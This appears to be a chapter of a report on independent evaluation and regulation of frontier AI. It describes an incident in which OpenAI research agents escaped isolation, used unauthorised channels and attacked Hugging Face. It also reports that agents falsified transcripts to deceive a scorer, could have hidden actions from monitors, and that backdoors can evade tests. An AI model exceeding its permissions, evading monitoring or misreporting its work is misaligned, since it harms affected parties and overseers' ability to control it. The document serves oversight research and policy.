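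A model's good record in ChatGPT would have been misleading evidence of how it would behave in a test without ChatGPT's protections. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. The scope of formal assessments was also a problem, because the processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, apply to released models and only in some cases to internal ones. The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

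Of the controls, the isolation failed most visibly, but people had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to the same kind of test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents got out again the next day. The leaders handling the response hadn't understood that the agents were communicating, so they restarted the tests without knowing an important part of the cause.

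An automatic pause for unacknowledged alerts would not have helped on 27 June, because staff did respond. OpenAI's newer rule, which requires a pause unless staff can show that a severe alert is false, might have helped, since the alert was genuine, but only if someone had recognised it as severe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run.

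Interpretability evidence was also available. Many agents wrote openly in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part for that reason. No monitor was running at the time, but OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, but even a weaker monitor would have been more useful than none.

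Stopping the models also took at least ten days. OpenAI began to halt the tests on 19 July, and on 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models. It ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found one more version still running on 29 July. A company can't quickly stop a system without a complete list of the copies in use, so the inventory at the start of a risk assessment is also part of the stop mechanism.

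The agents also made the records less reliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, apparently to deceive the program that scored them. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers should store agents' records where nobody can alter them. This protects a record only once it is stored, so agents must also be unable to tamper with the software that creates it.

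OpenAI concluded from the incident that each security aim needs several overlapping, independent controls, and it rebuilt its research systems accordingly. On 20 September, another research model still gained limited internet access through a configuration error. This time OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its product safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

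## Independent checking and the access it needs

A developer may overlook a weakness like the one outside reviewers found in OpenAI's monitoring, or leave it out of its report. Even a complete and honest report depends on the developer's own choices.

### Choices behind a developer's report

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that AI developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. She gives the example of OpenAI's capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI counted refusals as successes, treating the model as able but unwilling to do the task. She considers this defensible, but OpenAI did not identify it in the system card as a judgement rather than a technical necessity.

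The choice of how to count refusals can reverse a result. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, refuses 30 and fails 30, while its successor completes 55, refuses 5 and fails 40. Measured capability falls from 70% to 60% if refusals count as successes, but rises from 40% to 55% if they count as failures. Under a rule that understanding must keep pace with capability, the developer would have to do more only if refusals count as failures.

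When a developer stops testing matters just as much. An agent that fails one task in 100 will rarely complete 299 in a row, but a developer that restarts the count after each failure will eventually get such a series, after about 1,900 tasks on average. If it reports only the last 299, its report will look the same as one from a developer whose agent passed on the first attempt.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, accepts that outside assessment can add methodological independence and expertise, but its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends it only "where appropriate", which gives developers one more judgement to make. Martino Lena adds that extra experts won't help much if they grade a model against the developer's own standards. She wants the regulator to keep a public list of the steps at which developers make such judgements, so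 that each has to state what it decided and why.

### Five levels of access

What a checker can establish depends on what the developer lets it see.

| Access | Claims a checker can test | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Forecasts, error rates and consistency; whether an explanation predicts the effect of changing an input | Low, though someone could train a copy on enough answers |
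| Reasoning text | Whether the text is readable, mentions planted hints and lets a monitor catch misconduct | Competitors could train on it, and it may contain dangerous details that the answer omits |
| Internal activity and weights | Whether a probe detects what the developer claims; whether changing a component changes behaviour | A thief who copies the weights has the model for good and can remove its safeguards |
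| Training records | Whether graders rewarded tidy reasoning; whether the training data included the test questions | Exposure of trade secrets and personal data |
| Staff and procedures | Whether the developer reported every test; whether people can stop the system in time | Outsiders learn the weak points in the developer's defences |

Suppose the pump agent's supplier claims that the agent treats drills and real emergencies alike. A checker who sees only outputs can disguise some drills and compare the results. If she can also read the agent's reasoning text, she may find remarks that an alarm looks like a drill. If she has the weights, she can suppress the components linked to that recognition and see whether the agent behaves worse. Training records would show whether the supplier had trained the agent on old drills, and an engineer might mention a strange result that was left out of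 the report.

Deeper access doesn't always replace shallower access. A checker who has the weights but no training records can't easily tell whether a model solved a test or memorized the answers. In the 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective, the teams that succeeded had both the weights and the training records.

Evaluators can reduce the security risk by working on the developer's premises, or by sending in test programs and receiving only the results. Bengio and colleagues describe an ideal in which the evaluator can't reach the model's parameters and the developer can't see which tests the evaluator runs, which protects both the model and the tests. Developers have been slower to adopt such methods than researchers have been to design them. The methods also have a drawback for interpretability, because an evaluator who receives only a score may miss an odd pattern that would have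 led to a better question.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has the strongest powers of any body that checks frontier models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate a model under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. An evaluation must aim to assess compliance or investigate systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 92*). TNW (2026) reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert about a specific risk.

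The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules on access. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can request the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can ask for everything the developer's employees can access, and can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law.

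The Office could use these powers to run interpretability probes and interventions on a closed model. But Article 55 doesn't require developers to make models understandable, so the Office would probably struggle to fine a developer only because nobody can explain its model.

So far, the Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. In November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused, with which models, and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes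 com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

The AI Act may also leave a gap. Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that it generally does not cover internal research models or tests done before a model reaches the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype, so the Office's powers could be weakest over the kind of model behind the clearest recent failure.

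### American states and the federal government

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. A year after the law passed, California still has to settle which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. The state also needs stronger evaluators and enough information about serious incidents, which suggests that government verification is lagging behind the trust placed in companies.

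The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted part of this problem in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), warning that without a robust requirement for outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

SB 53 doesn't require interpretability, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that cites an interpretability result to show that its model is safe could therefore face a penalty if it misrepresents that result. This creates an awkward incentive to say nothing about interpretability, since a developer that does so avoids the risk.

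In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither requires auditors to examine a model's internals. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that the governor also asked experts to advise by November on whether to require evaluators inside the leading companies and whether to define an adequate audit. The second question matters more for interpretability, because without a definition, even a thorough audit by a registered auditor could cover only paperwork.

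Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 inspired similar laws in Illinois (SB 315) and New York (the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027). A law built on that model covers interpretability only if a developer includes it in its own safety framework.

Federal checking is less open. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. A group led by the National Security Agency was to design it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that such reviews are reasonable but objects that the White House has kept the framework secret. She points out that export controls have long combined published thresholds with classified methods. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers look at a model's internals,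 and a developer can't cite the review as public evidence of interpretability.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to monitor their systems' capabilities, check whether the systems follow human intentions, and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company could keep all these promises with behavioural tests alone.

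### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to admit them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Employee-level access would cover all five rows of the table, so these pledges could let outsiders do more interpretability work than most of the laws do.

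On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Of the arrangements described here, Goodfire's involves interpretability most directly, because its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months assessing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The last claim concerns monitorability. Apollo's assessment follows the method in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which the developer states its safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them.

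Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but says the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because each evaluator gets the access OpenAI thinks its task needs rather than the access an employee would have. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which is valuable because readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

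Independence is harder to secure than access. The open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026) calls for evaluators that are not owned or governed by AI companies, do no other significant business with them, and are not paid based on their findings. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the employment check in the same group's detailed standard misses pending job offers and recent employment. The standard also can't remove an evaluator's fear that it won't be invited back after a harsh report. The pool of experts is small enough for these problems to matter. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

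An evaluator can also depend on a company's technology. TNW objects that OpenAI, the subject of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, also funded the investigation and supplied the AI model that helped analyse the evidence. The investigators couldn't rule out that this model had lied to them, since a version of it had taken part in the attack.

The EU's rules are stricter about contracts with AI providers. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against the organisations with the most experience inside the companies. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains that the AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators on qualifications and independence. The AI Office will hold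 a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* lists publication rights and cooling-off periods among the open questions.

### Claims that something is absent

Regulators would most like assurance that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, such as a routine for behaving well only in tests. Orgad and colleagues consider showing this the central challenge for regulation and call it "largely unsolved, even for public or open-weight models". They don't argue this at length, but other parts of their paper suggest reasons. Many studies use small models or simplified tasks, such as predicting a single word, so their methods may miss a mechanism that works over many steps. Researchers often fail to compare methods properly or to check that they work on other models. Most methods also need the weights, which developers of closed models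 rarely share. But access can't be the only obstacle, because the problem remains for models whose weights anyone can download.

One successful intervention can show that a mechanism exists, but to show that it doesn't, a checker would have to rule out every combination of parts that might produce the behaviour, on inputs that nobody has tried. Behavioural tests can't rule out a behaviour either. Bengio and colleagues note that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on the worst a model can do.

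Someone who wants to hide a mechanism can make the search harder still. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret signal, that no efficient test of the model's outputs will find. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. In some simple kinds of network, even a checker with the weights and training data would fail to find it. Accidental faults may be less well hidden, but a regulator can't assume that every fault is accidental.

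A checker can instead certify what it searched for, how well the search works and what it found. A certificate for the pump agent might read:

> We searched version 4.2 for a mechanism that makes the agent act differently in drills and did not find one. The same search found the mechanism in 45 of 50 copies in which another team had planted it, and wrongly reported it in 2 of 50 copies without it.

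The detection rate here is 90%, with a plausible range from about 79% to 96%, and it applies only to mechanisms like the planted ones. A second search helps only if it catches mechanisms the first one misses. Two searches that each find 60% of planted mechanisms will together miss 16% if their misses are independent, but 40% if they both miss the same ones. The checker can measure how much the misses overlap by running both searches on the same copies.

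She can also certify facts that make the missing proof less important. She can confirm that the agent's login doesn't allow it to close the hospital's valve, that no grader rewarded the agent for tidy reasoning, or that staff stopped it within two minutes in an unannounced rehearsal. The first is a claim of absence that she can check, because it concerns permissions that people wrote. It may be more useful to the hospital than any finding about the agent's weights.

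### Questions for a submission

An answer in the right-hand column means that the developer has not established the claim and that the checker should refuse to certify it. Such an answer doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

| Question | Answer that should count as failure |
|---|---|
| Who chose the measures and test cases, and when? | The developer chose them after seeing results |
| How many tests did the developer run, and why did it stop? | It has no complete log, or reports only the final series |
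| Is the tested system the one that customers will use? | The model, tools or instructions have changed since the test |
| How accurate were the advance forecasts for each type of task? | The developer gives only an average, or wrote the forecasts afterwards |
| Which changes in behaviour did the explanation correctly predict? | None, or only changes in the examples used to develop it |
| How did the system behave when it showed no sign of recognising a test? | The developer didn't check |
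| If a search found nothing, how often does it find planted examples? | Nobody knows, or the developer tuned the search on those examples |
| What access did the checker request and not receive? | The developer withheld something needed to test the claim |
| What would the checker lose by reporting a failure? | Its fee or a promised job |
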